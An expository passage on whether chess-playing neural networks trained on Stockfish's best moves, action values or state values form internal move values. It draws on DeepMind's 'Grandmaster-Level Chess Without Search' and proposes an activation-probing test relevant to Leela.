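The most controlled comparison would keep the network and the positions the same and change only the training target. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind came close to this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions in 10 million human games and the legal moves in each position. They trained transformers to predict the value of a given move, the value of the position, or the move Stockfish rated best.

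If Stockfish's evaluations were those of the three-move example, the position would provide the following training data:

| Target | Training data from the position |
|---|---|
| Action values | A is worth 0.1, B is worth 0.3, C is worth 0.0 |
| State value | The position is worth 0.3 |
| Best move | B |
| Visit shares, as in AlphaZero and Leela | 0.21 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.06 for C |

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned action values from about 15 billion examples. It chose the move with the highest predicted value, without any search, and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against human players.

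When the three kinds of network learned from the same games, the one trained on action values did best. But it had far more training data, because every legal move in a position was a separate example for it. With equal numbers of examples, most of its advantage disappeared. A network can therefore learn to choose moves about as well from the moves alone as from their values, at least at the scale of that test. This weakens the argument that a strong policy must contain values but doesn't refute it, since the network trained on moves might have formed values internally.

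Ruoss and colleagues compared how well the networks played and solved puzzles, which can't answer that question. Researchers could answer it by comparing the networks' activations, training the same kind of probe on each network to predict Stockfish's action values. The action-value network would be a positive control. It has to compute the value of the move it receives as input, so if a probe failed there, the probe would be at fault. The test would be the network trained on best moves, again with a probe on its outputs as the baseline.

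Stockfish's labels have a practical advantage over visit shares in such a test because they don't depend on an earlier version of the network. With visit shares, the activations might contain the earlier version's prior, which a probe could use to reconstruct the values.

A positive result would be relevant to Leela because the best move is a less informative training target than the visit shares, which are graded. If a network formed graded values even from best-move labels, there would be at least as much reason to expect them in a network trained on visit shares. A negative result would transfer less well, since the visit shares might supply the information about the size of the differences that the best move leaves out.
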